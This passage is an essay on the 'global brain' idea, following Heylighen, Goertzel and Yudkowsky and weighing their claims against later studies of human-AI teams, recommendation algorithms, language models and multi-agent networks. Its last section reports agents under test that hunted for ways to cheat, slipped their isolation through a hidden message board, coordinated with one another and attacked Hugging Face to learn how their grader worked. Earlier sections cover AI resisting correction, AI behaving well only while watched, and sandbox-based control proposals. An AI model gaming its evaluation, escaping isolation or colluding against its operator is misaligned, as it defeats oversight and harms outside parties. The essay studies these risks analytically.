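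Heylighen knew that markets produce booms, busts, inequality and pollution, and that governments correct them with taxes and rules. He expected the global brain to need similar corrections, and proposed a supranational body "representing all users, such as the present World-Wide Web Consortium". He argued that good rules increase freedom, just as drivers who must all keep to the same side of the road can travel more safely and reach more places.

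The traffic code is an easy case, because drivers don't care much which side of the road they drive on as long as everyone uses the same one. The Consortium mostly deals with problems of that kind. It publishes technical standards, which browser makers follow because compatible pages are useful to them. Its members are mainly companies and other organizations that pay to belong, and it cannot make a company give up a profitable practice. A body that could do that would look more like a government, and users would need a way to remove its leaders.

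In a message of October 2000, Goertzel considered a central authority that would admit only well-behaved AI programs to the internet. He called it "benevolent fascism" and concluded that it could never work because nobody owns the Net. The two founders of the Global Brain Group thus disagreed about whether anyone could regulate a global brain.

### Privacy, conformity and the Borg

Heylighen proposed protecting privacy by technical means. The learning rules require the number of people who go from one page to another, but not their names. He wanted a standard that would let a server record that some user X had moved from page A to page B without revealing who X was. Personal preferences would stay on the user's own computer. He conceded that no such standard existed and that many firms already collected information about their users.

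This would be enough for the frequency rule, which counts single moves. Transitivity also requires the network to record that the same X went on to page C, so X needs a label that lasts for the whole visit. A long path can identify someone even if no name is attached. Very few people would go from the page of a village football club to the staff pages of a small firm and then to a clinic for a rare disease. Paths therefore become harder to keep anonymous as the network learns more from them.

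A second fear was that the learning rules would impose the tastes of the majority. Heylighen repeated that the author's own links would stay in place. He added that each website adapts to its own visitors, so even tiny minorities, such as quantum gravity researchers or followers of the Heaven's Gate cult, could find one another. People who fit into no group could still get recommendations of their own.

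In his first reply, Heylighen overlooks his own point elsewhere in the FAQ that a person can attend to only a few dozen messages a day. If attention is that scarce, putting a popular link at the top of a page draws readers away from the others, even though the others remain. The order of the lists steered visitors this way in the noun experiments. His second reply is stronger, but a network that helps every group find its own members will also help hate groups, as he admits, and it gives members less reason to meet people who disagree with them.

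The Borg, a species in *Star Trek* whose members share one mind, represented the fear of losing one's individuality altogether. Heylighen argued from the ant colony that members need to differ. He supported this with the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds roughly that a system needs at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance it must handle. The law gives a good reason to want a diverse global brain, but does not ensure that we will get one. A global brain full of people who agree with one another would be less intelligent, but it would still be a global brain. An efficient collective might also value variety in people's methods while leaving them no choice about its goals.

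### Is "something plus brain" always better?

Heylighen answered the fear that humans would be replaced by appealing to evolution, which he said keeps and builds on instruments that have proved useful. Discarding the human brain after millions of years of trial and error would therefore be "anti-evolutionary", and "something plus brain will be always greater than just something". He added that this formula would not stop humanity from destroying itself.

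This is too strong as a claim about evolution. Eyes also took many millions of years to evolve, yet fish that moved into dark caves lost them. Evolution tends to keep an organ as long as its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so the brain's future would depend on how much it adds to the machine.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) have since measured that contribution in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

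The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the machine, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the machine was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. The review describes one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, with these results for two of them:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
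| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A little algebra shows why the stronger partner matters so much. Let $p_H$ be the share of cases that people get right alone and $p_A$ the share that the machine gets right. Assume that the two make their mistakes independently, and that the team accepts any answer on which they agree. The team then differs from the machine only where the person overrules it. Let $r$ be how often people overrule the machine when they are right and it is wrong, and $w$ how often they do so when they are wrong and it is right. The team's gain over the machine is

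$$r\,p_H(1-p_A) - w\,p_A(1-p_H).$$

For the hotel reviews, people would be right and the machine wrong in 15% of cases, and the machine would be right and people wrong in 33%. To break even, people would have to be more than twice as likely to overrule the machine when they were right as when they were wrong. For the birds, the shares are 22% and 14%, so people would improve the result even if they overruled the machine at random.

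Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a more general treatment without such a simple rule. They prove that a team can outdo both partners only if at least one can recognize and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people correct a machine less often when it is much better than they are, so in the formula $r$ falls as $p_A$ rises.

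Vaccaro and her colleagues' figures are dated in one respect. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. It answered 68.9% correctly. People recruited online scored 43.5% individually and 49.9% by majority vote, so pooling their judgements helped but left them far behind the model.

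Xu and colleagues then let a program choose between the human answer and the machine's, according to how confident each was. This raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a program that always chose correctly would have reached only about 78%. The accuracy figures imply that the model was right where people were wrong more than three times as often. Experts would probably have added more, since some of the questions came from tests written for people with doctorates.

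In another condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, its suggestions did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

Other recent work is similarly mixed. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a large empirical literature that typically fails to find human-AI teams that do better than both the person and the AI alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports gains of 2.1% to 5.8% in image-labelling tests. The gains were largest where the partners differed most in how well each could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed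 stock with advice from both an optimization program and a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, a person using only the program or the language model using it without a person.

The word "always" in Heylighen's formula is therefore wrong. Adding a person improves a machine's results when the person has knowledge the machine lacks and can tell when that is so. The experiments tested individuals and small groups on set questions, so they can't show what billions of people might add to a network. But they weaken his claim that people will remain in control. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, and this may have lowered performance where the machine was stronger. Heylighen argues that competition makes groups copy whatever works best. So if a company does better without a person checking the machine,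 its rivals will be under pressure to remove their human checks too.

### A Web that improves itself

In the FAQ's explanation of the Singularity, Heylighen compared Vinge's self-improving AI to a global brain "intelligent enough to improve its own thinking". He wrote that this self-improvement would mark the metasystem transition to a level far beyond present human intelligence.

At this step he also conceded that people would need safeguards. He had no design for them, and hoped that humanity would become more conscious of the dangers.

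Yudkowsky faced the same problem. Somebody has to state what people don't want in a form that a program can apply, and the program has to keep applying it after rewriting itself. Drawing the global brain's goals from all its users does not help, because a self-improving algorithm still needs a rule for turning billions of clicks into goals. If the rule rewards clicks, the algorithm will get better at producing clicks. Hibbard at least recognized that someone must choose the goals, and he wanted designers to give large machines the goal of human happiness.

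Agreeing on a safeguard would be harder for a global brain than for a seed AI. The programmers of a seed AI can agree on one among themselves, but a safeguard for the Web would need the consent of the people who run its servers, and any of them might get a faster system by leaving it out.

### The two visions side by side

The table compares Heylighen's global brain with Yudkowsky's seed AI.

| | Global brain | Seed AI |
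|---|---|---|
| Where the intelligence sits | in the links between people, documents and programs all over the world | in one program, which starts on its makers' computers |
| Who sets the goals | all users, through what they do, with corrections by a regulating body | a few programmers, through the goals they design and what they teach |
| When people can intervene | at any time, but only by wide agreement | easily at first, and later only if the AI accepts correction |
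| What stopping it means | billions of people give up a network they depend on | the makers switch off a machine, while it is still confined to theirs |
| How fast it grows | as fast as people adopt new tools and standards | as fast as it can find improvements to itself, which Yudkowsky expected to be very fast |
| How it typically fails | through side effects that many people see and nobody can stop alone | through a mistake in its goals, which it pursues with growing ability |

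A seed AI is easiest to stop at the beginning, when a single team could do so without asking anyone. The team could also test the program before connecting it to the internet. Yudkowsky suggested keeping a young AI offline until it understood what Friendliness meant. Nobody can test a global brain in isolation, because it would not be a global brain without the world's people connected to it. But people can keep adjusting a network for as long as they are part of it, whereas a seed AI with the wrong goals might prevent its makers from correcting it once it was more capable than they were.

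The value of such adjustments depends on how fast the system's abilities grow, and Heylighen's regulator makes sense only if they grow slowly. Suppose a regulating body needs two years to agree on a rule. If the system's abilities double every year, it will be four times as capable when the rule takes effect. If they double every month, it will be about 17 million times as capable, and the rule will apply to a system unlike any the regulators have seen.

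A global brain that took decades to form could still fail suddenly in a crisis lasting hours, such as a financial collapse, which Heylighen warned of at the Brussels workshop.

People would also have trouble knowing when to intervene. Heylighen expected the reasons for a global brain's decisions to be too numerous for any one person to grasp, but thought the system could pick out the most important ones. This would help users who want to know why they got a recommendation, but it would not help much if the system chose the reasons badly, since nobody could check what it had left out. A seed AI would be easier to check at first, because its code had to be clear enough for the program itself to understand, so its programmers could probably read it too. They would lose this advantage as the program rewrote itself.

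A global brain would help everyone pursue their goals, including people who wanted to build bombs. Heylighen left it to politics to decide what to restrict, but he had no design for regulators to enforce. A seed AI would instead give enormous influence to the few people who chose its goals. Yudkowsky put his effort into the AI's design, and in May 2003 Hibbard criticized the Singularity Institute's analysis for failing to recognize the importance of the political process in making AI safe.

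### Goertzel's position between them

Goertzel wanted engineered minds, as Yudkowsky did, but he wanted many of them, living on the internet among people. He respected Yudkowsky's work on safety, and *Creating Friendly AI* quotes him calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years. But in October 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that grew slowly and still worked within a human economy. Yudkowsky expected a much faster rise, and hoped Goertzel would at least agree to design for that case.

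In his message of the same month, Goertzel said he worried more about evil people using AI than about AI becoming evil on its own, since programs would develop by serving people instead of fighting for food. He would make each Webmind happier when those around it were happy. He expected this to work well until someone introduced a selfish Webmind, which could exploit the others and "make itself king". Others would then imitate it, and the compassionate society would dissolve.

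Having ruled out a central authority, Goertzel proposed that compassionate Webminds refuse to deal with selfish ones. A simple model shows when this would work. Suppose an honest program earns $b$ from each deal and a selfish one earns $b + s$. After each deal a program has a probability $\delta$ of staying in business for another, and others recognize a selfish program with probability $q$ and shut it out for good. The honest program then expects to earn $b/(1-\delta)$ in all, and the selfish one $(b+s)/(1-\delta(1-q))$. Honesty pays better if

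$$\frac{s}{b} < \frac{\delta q}{1-\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.99$ and a 5% chance of recognition, selfishness is profitable only if it adds about five times the normal profit to each deal. If selfish programs learn to hide and the chance falls to 0.5%, it only needs to add about half the normal profit. Goertzel expected such an arms race, and expected honest programs to suffer because they looked selfish.

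The weakest point of the plan is its assumption that exclusion is permanent. Goertzel wrote that a Webmind could clone itself and that later versions might rewrite their own code. A program that others had shut out could therefore return as a new one with a clean record, and ostracism would barely affect it. To prevent this, somebody would have to issue identities that programs couldn't forge, which would bring back the authority he had rejected.

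By May 2002, Webmind Inc. had failed and Goertzel had begun a new system called Novamente. That month he turned to the values of a single self-improving mind, asking in *Thoughts on AI Morality* which values would survive as it repeatedly rewrote itself and how designers could instil them (Goertzel, 2002).

Goertzel based his answer on the dual network, now stressing that the more abstract ideas in its hierarchy control the rest. He thought a value system would last only if it had the same structure. Yudkowsky wanted to put Friendliness, which Goertzel paraphrased as "Be good to humans", at the top. Goertzel considered this value too concrete for that position and unnatural for a mind very different from ours, and he expected self-modification to overturn it.

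He therefore divided values into easy and hard ones. The easy values are abstract enough for a program to measure from the start. They include creating new patterns, keeping patterns diverse and preserving old ones that have proved useful. Novamente's programmers could wire a component called a PleasureNode to respond to these. The hard values concern life and happiness, concepts that a young AI lacks. Teachers would have to instil them by giving the system pleasure when it was among living things and happy people.

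Goertzel's team found that early AI prototypes needed an explicit goal of staying healthy, because a program has to recognize immediately that using up all the memory is bad. In theory, an AI with good values would not need a separate goal of self-preservation, since it could work out that staying healthy helps it do good. Goertzel thought designers might remove the goal later.

He warned that a system unable to recognize human happiness might become superintelligent while caring only about things like mathematics and astronomical data. He said it was "anybody's guess" whether any values would survive repeated self-modification, and that the hard ones had "at least a prayer of survival".

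Goertzel's theory implies that the values most likely to last are the ones that protect people least. An AI could create new patterns, keep them diverse and preserve useful old ones by storing records of human culture, and still use the land we live on for computers. If abstract values are stable, Goertzel has explained how to build an AI that doesn't change, but not why it would remain good. Compassion, which he considered the key to treating humans well, is one of the values that have to be taught.

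Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, a reply written the same month, attacked the theory itself. He thought Goertzel had confused how general a concept is with its place among a mind's goals. People's goals mostly concern what psychologists call basic-level categories, such as "dog", which is more general than "spaniel" but less general than "animal". These are the most general categories that people can still picture and handle in one way, which makes them useful to think with. Yudkowsky expected that much of Friendliness would consist of such categories, and that an AI could come to find them natural too. He argued that even very abstract goals could stay stable if the AI got feedback from experience and tied them to concrete examples.

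He was right that an abstract concept need not be controlling. A parent may care about one particular child more than about life in general, and that concrete value is often the last the parent would give up. But his alternative relies on human psychology. Basic-level categories suit creatures with human eyes and hands, and an AI that lacks these might categorize the world differently.

A few days earlier, Goertzel and Yudkowsky had argued about whether anyone could settle such questions in advance. Goertzel compared a self-modifying mind to the weather, whose stability meteorologists had misjudged until they understood chaos. He thought the real study of stable goals would begin once researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that an AI, unlike the weather, would make choices and try to improve itself, and that anyone who saw only random drift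 would miss the forces that kept it on course.

Both had a point. Unlike a storm, an AI that wanted to remain Friendly would try to, but it could still make mistakes when rewriting the program that holds that goal. Experiments could show how often such mistakes happen, but they would reveal less about an AI that behaved well only because its teachers controlled its rewards. Such an AI would pass every test while it was at the level of a chimpanzee, and would behave differently only once it no longer needed its teachers.

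The time available for experiments depends on how fast an AI improves itself. In a discussion that Hibbard quoted in May 2003, Goertzel wrote that the key division was between people who thought a "hard takeoff" reasonably likely and those who expected true AI to arrive gradually. If it arrives gradually, people can learn from weak systems before they build strong ones, and Heylighen's regulator would have time to act. If it arrives fast, the first self-improving system needs the right goals from the start. Goertzel never accepted that this required proof in advance. *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives his name, the "Scary Idea", for the Singularity Institute's claim that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race.

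## How the predictions fared after 2001

Some of the predictions came with dates. Heylighen told *New Scientist* in 2000 that the whole Web might organize itself within five years, and Goertzel bet in 2001 that a global Web mind would take no more than ten. Both were wrong. Vinge expected superhuman minds by 2030, so his forecast is still open. The undated claims are harder to judge, and most of the evidence on them comes from people who were not trying to test the global brain idea.

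### The Global Brain Institute and challenge propagation

Heylighen kept working on the idea. In 2012, his research centre in Brussels used a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation to create a Global Brain Institute, according to Center Leo Apostel's *Global Brain and the Future Information Society*.

The Institute's main theory appears in Heylighen's paper *Challenge Propagation*, which extends spreading activation from words to agents. A challenge is anything that prompts an agent to act, including opportunities as well as problems, according to *Challenge propagation*, a summary on an Athabasca University site. An agent deals with the part of a challenge it can handle and passes on the rest. For example, a nurse who sees several patients with the same strange rash might send water from their wells to a chemist, who finds arsenic and calls an engineer. The problem itself changes at each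 step, unlike in spreading activation, where only a score moves along the links.

Most of the intelligence in such a network lies in knowing whom to ask. Suppose only one of 1,000 agents can finish a job. If the agents pass it around at random, never to the same agent twice, it reaches the right one after about 500 attempts on average. If each agent can rule out half of the remaining candidates, it takes about ten.

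The Institute wrote software to simulate these networks and proposed to interpret the patterns in the flow of information as collective intelligence. A simulation can show that problems travel efficiently under the rules its designers chose, but real people may keep a profitable opportunity to themselves or pass an unpleasant problem to somebody who can't solve it either. The theory needed a test on a real network, with a measure of success other than the flow of information.

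### Return to Eden

Heylighen made his boldest forecast in "Return to Eden?", a chapter in a 2014 book that Goertzel co-edited. Its abstract, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, predicts that superhuman intelligence will be spread over all people and artifacts instead of being concentrated in a single AI system. Within a few decades, this global brain would acquire practical versions of four divine attributes. It would know everything needed to solve our problems, be available everywhere, supply any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Heylighen later recommended the scenario as a "much needed counterweight" to gloomy predictions, including those about superintelligent robots.

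He also described four dangers on the way:

- failures that cascade through a highly connected world
- "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality
- the loss of human abilities through a passive way of life
- a conservative backlash against rapid change

The first two predictions have held up well. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Conspiracy theories about Covid-19 spread widely during the pandemic. Heylighen suggested a "global immune system" as a precaution, but to remove psychological parasites it would have to decide which beliefs count as parasites, and people disagree strongly about that.

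Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024), in *The Third Story of the Universe*, treat the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence for the planetary superorganism. Scientists who collaborated over the internet isolated an unknown virus, sequenced its genome and developed vaccines in record time. Heylighen and his co-authors add that the world avoided famine, economic collapse and persistent recession. The vaccines are a good example of people achieving more together than they could alone, but they support only the modest claim that society thinks collectively, which doesn't require a superorganism. The internet also spread conspiracy theories, and Heylighen and his co-authors acknowledge that the pandemic killed millions of people.

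They also say a "war on attention" amplifies dramatic and disconnected information, leaving people anxious and pessimistic. In 2000, Heylighen had expected the network to relieve information overload.

Heylighen has recently begun to experiment on people again. In *Collective Thinking*, he describes a public event in Brussels where about thirty participants edited the same Google document simultaneously, and says that it gave "first clues" about the power and limits of collective intelligence. *The Self-Organizing Universe* lists his 2026 posts, including one on AI and the future of humanity called "The Next Transition: Beyond Thinking". In another, he still wants people to be contributors, arguing that their role in the age of AI is to grow information and not merely to consume it.

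### The learning Web arrived as a central database

Heylighen and Bollen thought it would be very difficult or even impossible to run the Web on large stores of information kept apart from the pages, but companies have since done so. Google first ranked pages largely by the links that authors had written, and later also by what searchers clicked. In August 2024, an American court that ruled against Google in an antitrust case described one of these systems, Navboost, which uses records of past clicks to decide which results to show. Online shops and video sites also recommend what people with similar histories chose. No browser maker or server owner had to agree to a new protocol, because each company records what happens on its own service.

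These systems confirm that a network can learn from its users on a very large scale. They also share a weakness with the noun experiments, in which the order of the list steered people's choices. Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed how strong this effect can be in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw no download counts. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more popular in these worlds, but which songs became popular differed from world to world, and one song came first in one and fortieth in another. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely won, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

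Feedback of this kind matters more because clicks are not a good measure of what people value. In an invented example, 1,000 people see an angry headline and another 1,000 see a sober one. The angry headline gets 100 clicks, and 20 of those people are glad they clicked. The sober one gets 60 clicks, and 48 are glad. A system that ranks by clicks puts the angry headline first, although more than twice as many people were glad they clicked on the sober one.

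Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In early 2023 they asked about 800 users to judge posts that the platform's algorithm had picked for them, along with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm picks posts mainly by predicting whether users will reply, like or otherwise react. Users slightly preferred its selection overall, but not its political posts. Of the political posts it picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological list. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, users saw less anger but also fewer posts from the other political side.

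The ranking rule also affects users. In an experiment that Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, about 1,250 people used a browser extension that moved posts hostile to political opponents up or down in their feeds. After only ten days of this reordering, their feelings towards the other party had changed slightly, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

Heylighen and Bollen expected users to reject whatever was inadequate. The experiments suggest that users reject some of it when asked but keep it at the top by clicking on it. The experiments also support Hibbard's view that somebody has to choose the goals of a large machine, which the platform's owner currently does by choosing what to count.

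### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Psychologists meanwhile looked for collective intelligence in small groups. Individuals who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested whether groups show the same pattern. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. In the first of their two studies, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation among groups. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions in photographs of eyes and when no one dominated the conversation.

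*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), by Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a common factor, and reported that how a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skills did.

Critics doubt both the factor and the explanation. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and found that the factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They suspected that it partly reflected low effort by some participants. In *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), Bates and Gupta ran three studies and attributed about 80% of the differences between groups to members' individual IQs. If they are right, the best way to form an intelligent group is to recruit intelligent people, and the group's structure adds little.

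Even a robust factor would show only that groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others, not that groups are more intelligent than their best members. A result for five people in a room also doesn't carry over to five billion online. The finding about conversation fits poorly with the poker experiments that Heylighen and Campbell cited, in which groups did best when everything went through one person. Collecting cards is simpler than negotiating, so the best structure may depend on the task. None of this research supports the hope that connecting more people is enough to produce superhuman intelligence.

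### Language models learned from everyone's writing

Large language models are the best evidence for one part of the global brain idea. Heylighen had proposed to extract associations from text by counting, for instance, what share of the documents that mention "seagull" also mention "river". A language model estimates something more detailed, the probability of the next word (or piece of a word) given all the words before it:

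$$P(w_t \mid w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average of $-\log_2 P$ over an enormous amount of text, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. This value is 1 bit when $P$ is one half and 6.6 bits when $P$ is one in a hundred.

To predict how a sentence about a hungry seagull on a river bank will end, a language model has to learn something about what seagulls eat. It could not learn this by counting documents. The Cyc project had tried to enter such facts by hand, but language models learned them from text. Heylighen and Bollen were therefore right that machines would overcome the knowledge bottleneck once they could learn from what millions of people had written for other reasons.

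Several writers have connected large language models with the global brain. Vasilaki's *In Dialogue with Intelligence* (2025) describes the models as instances of collective human knowledge that come alive in dialogue. In *Large Language Models* (Stock and Stock, 2023), Gregory Stock, who had described Metaman thirty years earlier, told a conference that the membrane between the individual mind and the global mind "is thinning rapidly". Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk by the Microsoft economist Glen Weyl, who holds that superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years. He considers separating AI from people dangerous and unproductive. His position resembles Heylighen's claim that society already thinks, and is just as hard to refute.

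In other respects, language models do not fit the idea. A global brain was supposed to have no owner, and its links were supposed to change with every use. A single company trains a language model on computers it owns or rents and decides what goes into it. Conversations with the finished model do not change it unless the company uses them in later training. The people whose writing it learned from have no say in how it behaves. Some companies let anyone download their models, which spreads control over their use, but one organization still did the training.

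Companies also train models on human ratings of their answers. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) points out that users tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, so the models learn to agree with them. Goertzel's reward button for Webmind had the same flaw.

### A global brain with owners

Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, has done most to revive the term "global brain" for the age of language models. She argues that very capable AI systems will connect users, cloud services and sensors into one or more global brains. In her definition, a global brain:

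- adapts as a whole while its parts adapt to one another
- draws on a large part of the internet's content
- has many of the abilities of a human brain
- includes "nodes" such as people, data centres and cameras
- either pursues goals of its own or works under the control of an organization

She calls the kind of network that an organization controls "leashed in" and the other kind "autonomous". People become part of a network when they both supply information to it and receive feedback from it, as social media users already do. Unlike Heylighen, she thinks there may be more than one. One might grow out of a single company's services, such as Google's, and another might belong to a state or to no single organization. Google handles about 92% of searches, by her figure, and somebody whose office edits its files in Google Docs can't easily refuse to use it. Her account is more realistic than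 the FAQ's reassurance that people could abandon the network.

Schneider stresses the danger that services from competing companies will interact in ways nobody intended. Each company can test and correct its own product, but no company or government has the authority to control the combination. She compares testing products one at a time to studying one bird to explain a flock.

She believes that a global brain already exists or probably will within five to ten years, but her argument makes this claim hard to check. Her first premise requires "hyperintelligent" AI, which can have serious weaknesses alongside extreme strengths, so today's chatbots qualify. She also warns that even specialists may be unable to tell where such a network begins and ends. If so, someone who finds no global brain may have failed to recognize one.

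Schneider calls the older global brain hypothesis utopian and says its proponents failed to anticipate social media bubbles, cybersecurity threats and problems with AI alignment. This is partly unfair, because Mayer-Kress and Barczys warned about planted fake news in 1995 and Goertzel worried in 2000 that a selfish Webmind could exploit the others. But the proponents did not expect a few companies to own the network.

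Goertzel now treats ownership as the central problem. He runs SingularityNET, a company building a decentralized network for AI. In *The Path to Robust deAGI*, he proposes to prevent any single corporation or state from controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Communities would own the computers, the system would coordinate them with digital tokens, and participants would govern it through a blockchain, a shared record that no one party can alter. According to UX Magazine's *Decentralized AI Is the Future*, he is also building Hyperon, a successor to his earlier AI system OpenCog.

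This is close to his 2001 plan for many engineered minds on a network that nobody owns. But tokens can be bought and sold, so if voting power depends on token holdings, rich participants could acquire control. If the network did resist capture, it would also be hard to switch off.

### General intelligence spread across many agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind have raised a similar possibility in work on AI safety. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They call this a "patchwork AGI" and criticize safety research for mostly assuming a single powerful system.

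In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, a company wants a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first then combines the results. None of the four could have written the report alone. This is challenge propagation under another name, and it depends just as much on sending each piece of work to the right agent. Tomašev and colleagues expect standard protocols for communication between agents to matter as much as the agents' skills. Companies have already published two such protocols, which do roughly the job that Goertzel intended for KNOW.

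Their case rests partly on cost, since a cheap specialist is often good enough and the best general model is expensive, and partly on the gaps in individual systems. In December 2025 they wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. By May 2026 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated the figure for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. If single systems keep improving that fast, the first general intelligence may not need to be a patchwork, although companies would still have reason to connect agents.

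Heylighen insisted that people were essential components of the global brain. Tomašev and colleagues allow that agents might set all the objectives themselves and hire people for narrow tasks, such as physical work. They would still count the result as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

Unlike the writers of 2000, they offer a way to recognize a global brain. They recommend checking whether a network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also recommend watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information.

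For safety, they propose running agents in controlled markets, separated from the open internet, where designers set the rules and people approve actions that affect the outside world. Reputation systems, monitoring and regulation would add further protection. In 2000, Goertzel believed that nobody could impose such rules because nobody owns the Net. The proposal could work inside one company or a regulated marketplace. It would help much less with their main worry, a general intelligence that forms spontaneously among agents whose owners never joined the market.

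### Moltbook: a million agents with little to say to each other

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people are supposed only to watch, opened in late January 2026 and offered a crude test of these predictions. By 2 February it reported more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that some observers saw a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents.

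The early studies disagree. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments, and finds among them many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities.

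*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, which it calls "interaction without influence". Agents ignored feedback, and their writing seemed to depend on their underlying model or initial instructions rather than on their interactions with other agents. No lasting leaders emerged. The community had no shared memory, and agents referred to influential figures who did not exist. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* suggests that agents on the site may imitate human behaviour only superficially, without sustained exchange.

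These findings conflict less than they seem to. Language models are trained on a great deal of human discussion, so a crowd of them can reproduce its statistical patterns without learning from one another. Rewards might also change how much or where an agent posts without changing what it says, though this is a guess. The studies do conflict directly on whether agents respond to feedback.

People may also have written some of the posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, and cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), so this network of agents also has a corporate owner.

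Moltbook counts against the belief that enough connected units will produce a higher intelligence. It had more than a million registered agents, each able to write fluent prose, and according to the least favourable account, they did not even form a society. It is weaker evidence about patchwork AGI, because the site gave its agents no common problem to solve.

### The agents on the message board

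In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on computer security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, they found a way to leave messages for other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked.

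This comes closer than anything on Moltbook to what Tomašev and colleagues proposed to look for. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give the others information. The work covered only one kind of problem, so it falls well short of general intelligence. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records and said they were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

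The agents on the board organised themselves around a centre, as the groups in the poker experiments had. One agent, the designated successor of the agent that had started the board, acted as a coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point worked on something traceable to its instructions.

Heylighen and Campbell had argued that conflicts of interest make it hard for people to form a larger whole. These agents had few such conflicts. They ran on a handful of models from one company, and a trick that fooled the scoring program would have helped every agent that shared the problem without hurting the rest. Their cooperation doesn't show that independent agents with different owners would cooperate as well, but it suggests that Turchin's comparison with cells may suit copies of a program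 better than it suited people.

The episode supports Goertzel's expectation that engineered minds on a network would produce abilities that none of them had alone. It does not support Heylighen's belief that the network would share people's goals, because people did not take part in the board and the agents used it against their operator's wishes. As with a seed AI in its early stages, one company owned the agents and could end their runs. But OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July, a week after the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out.
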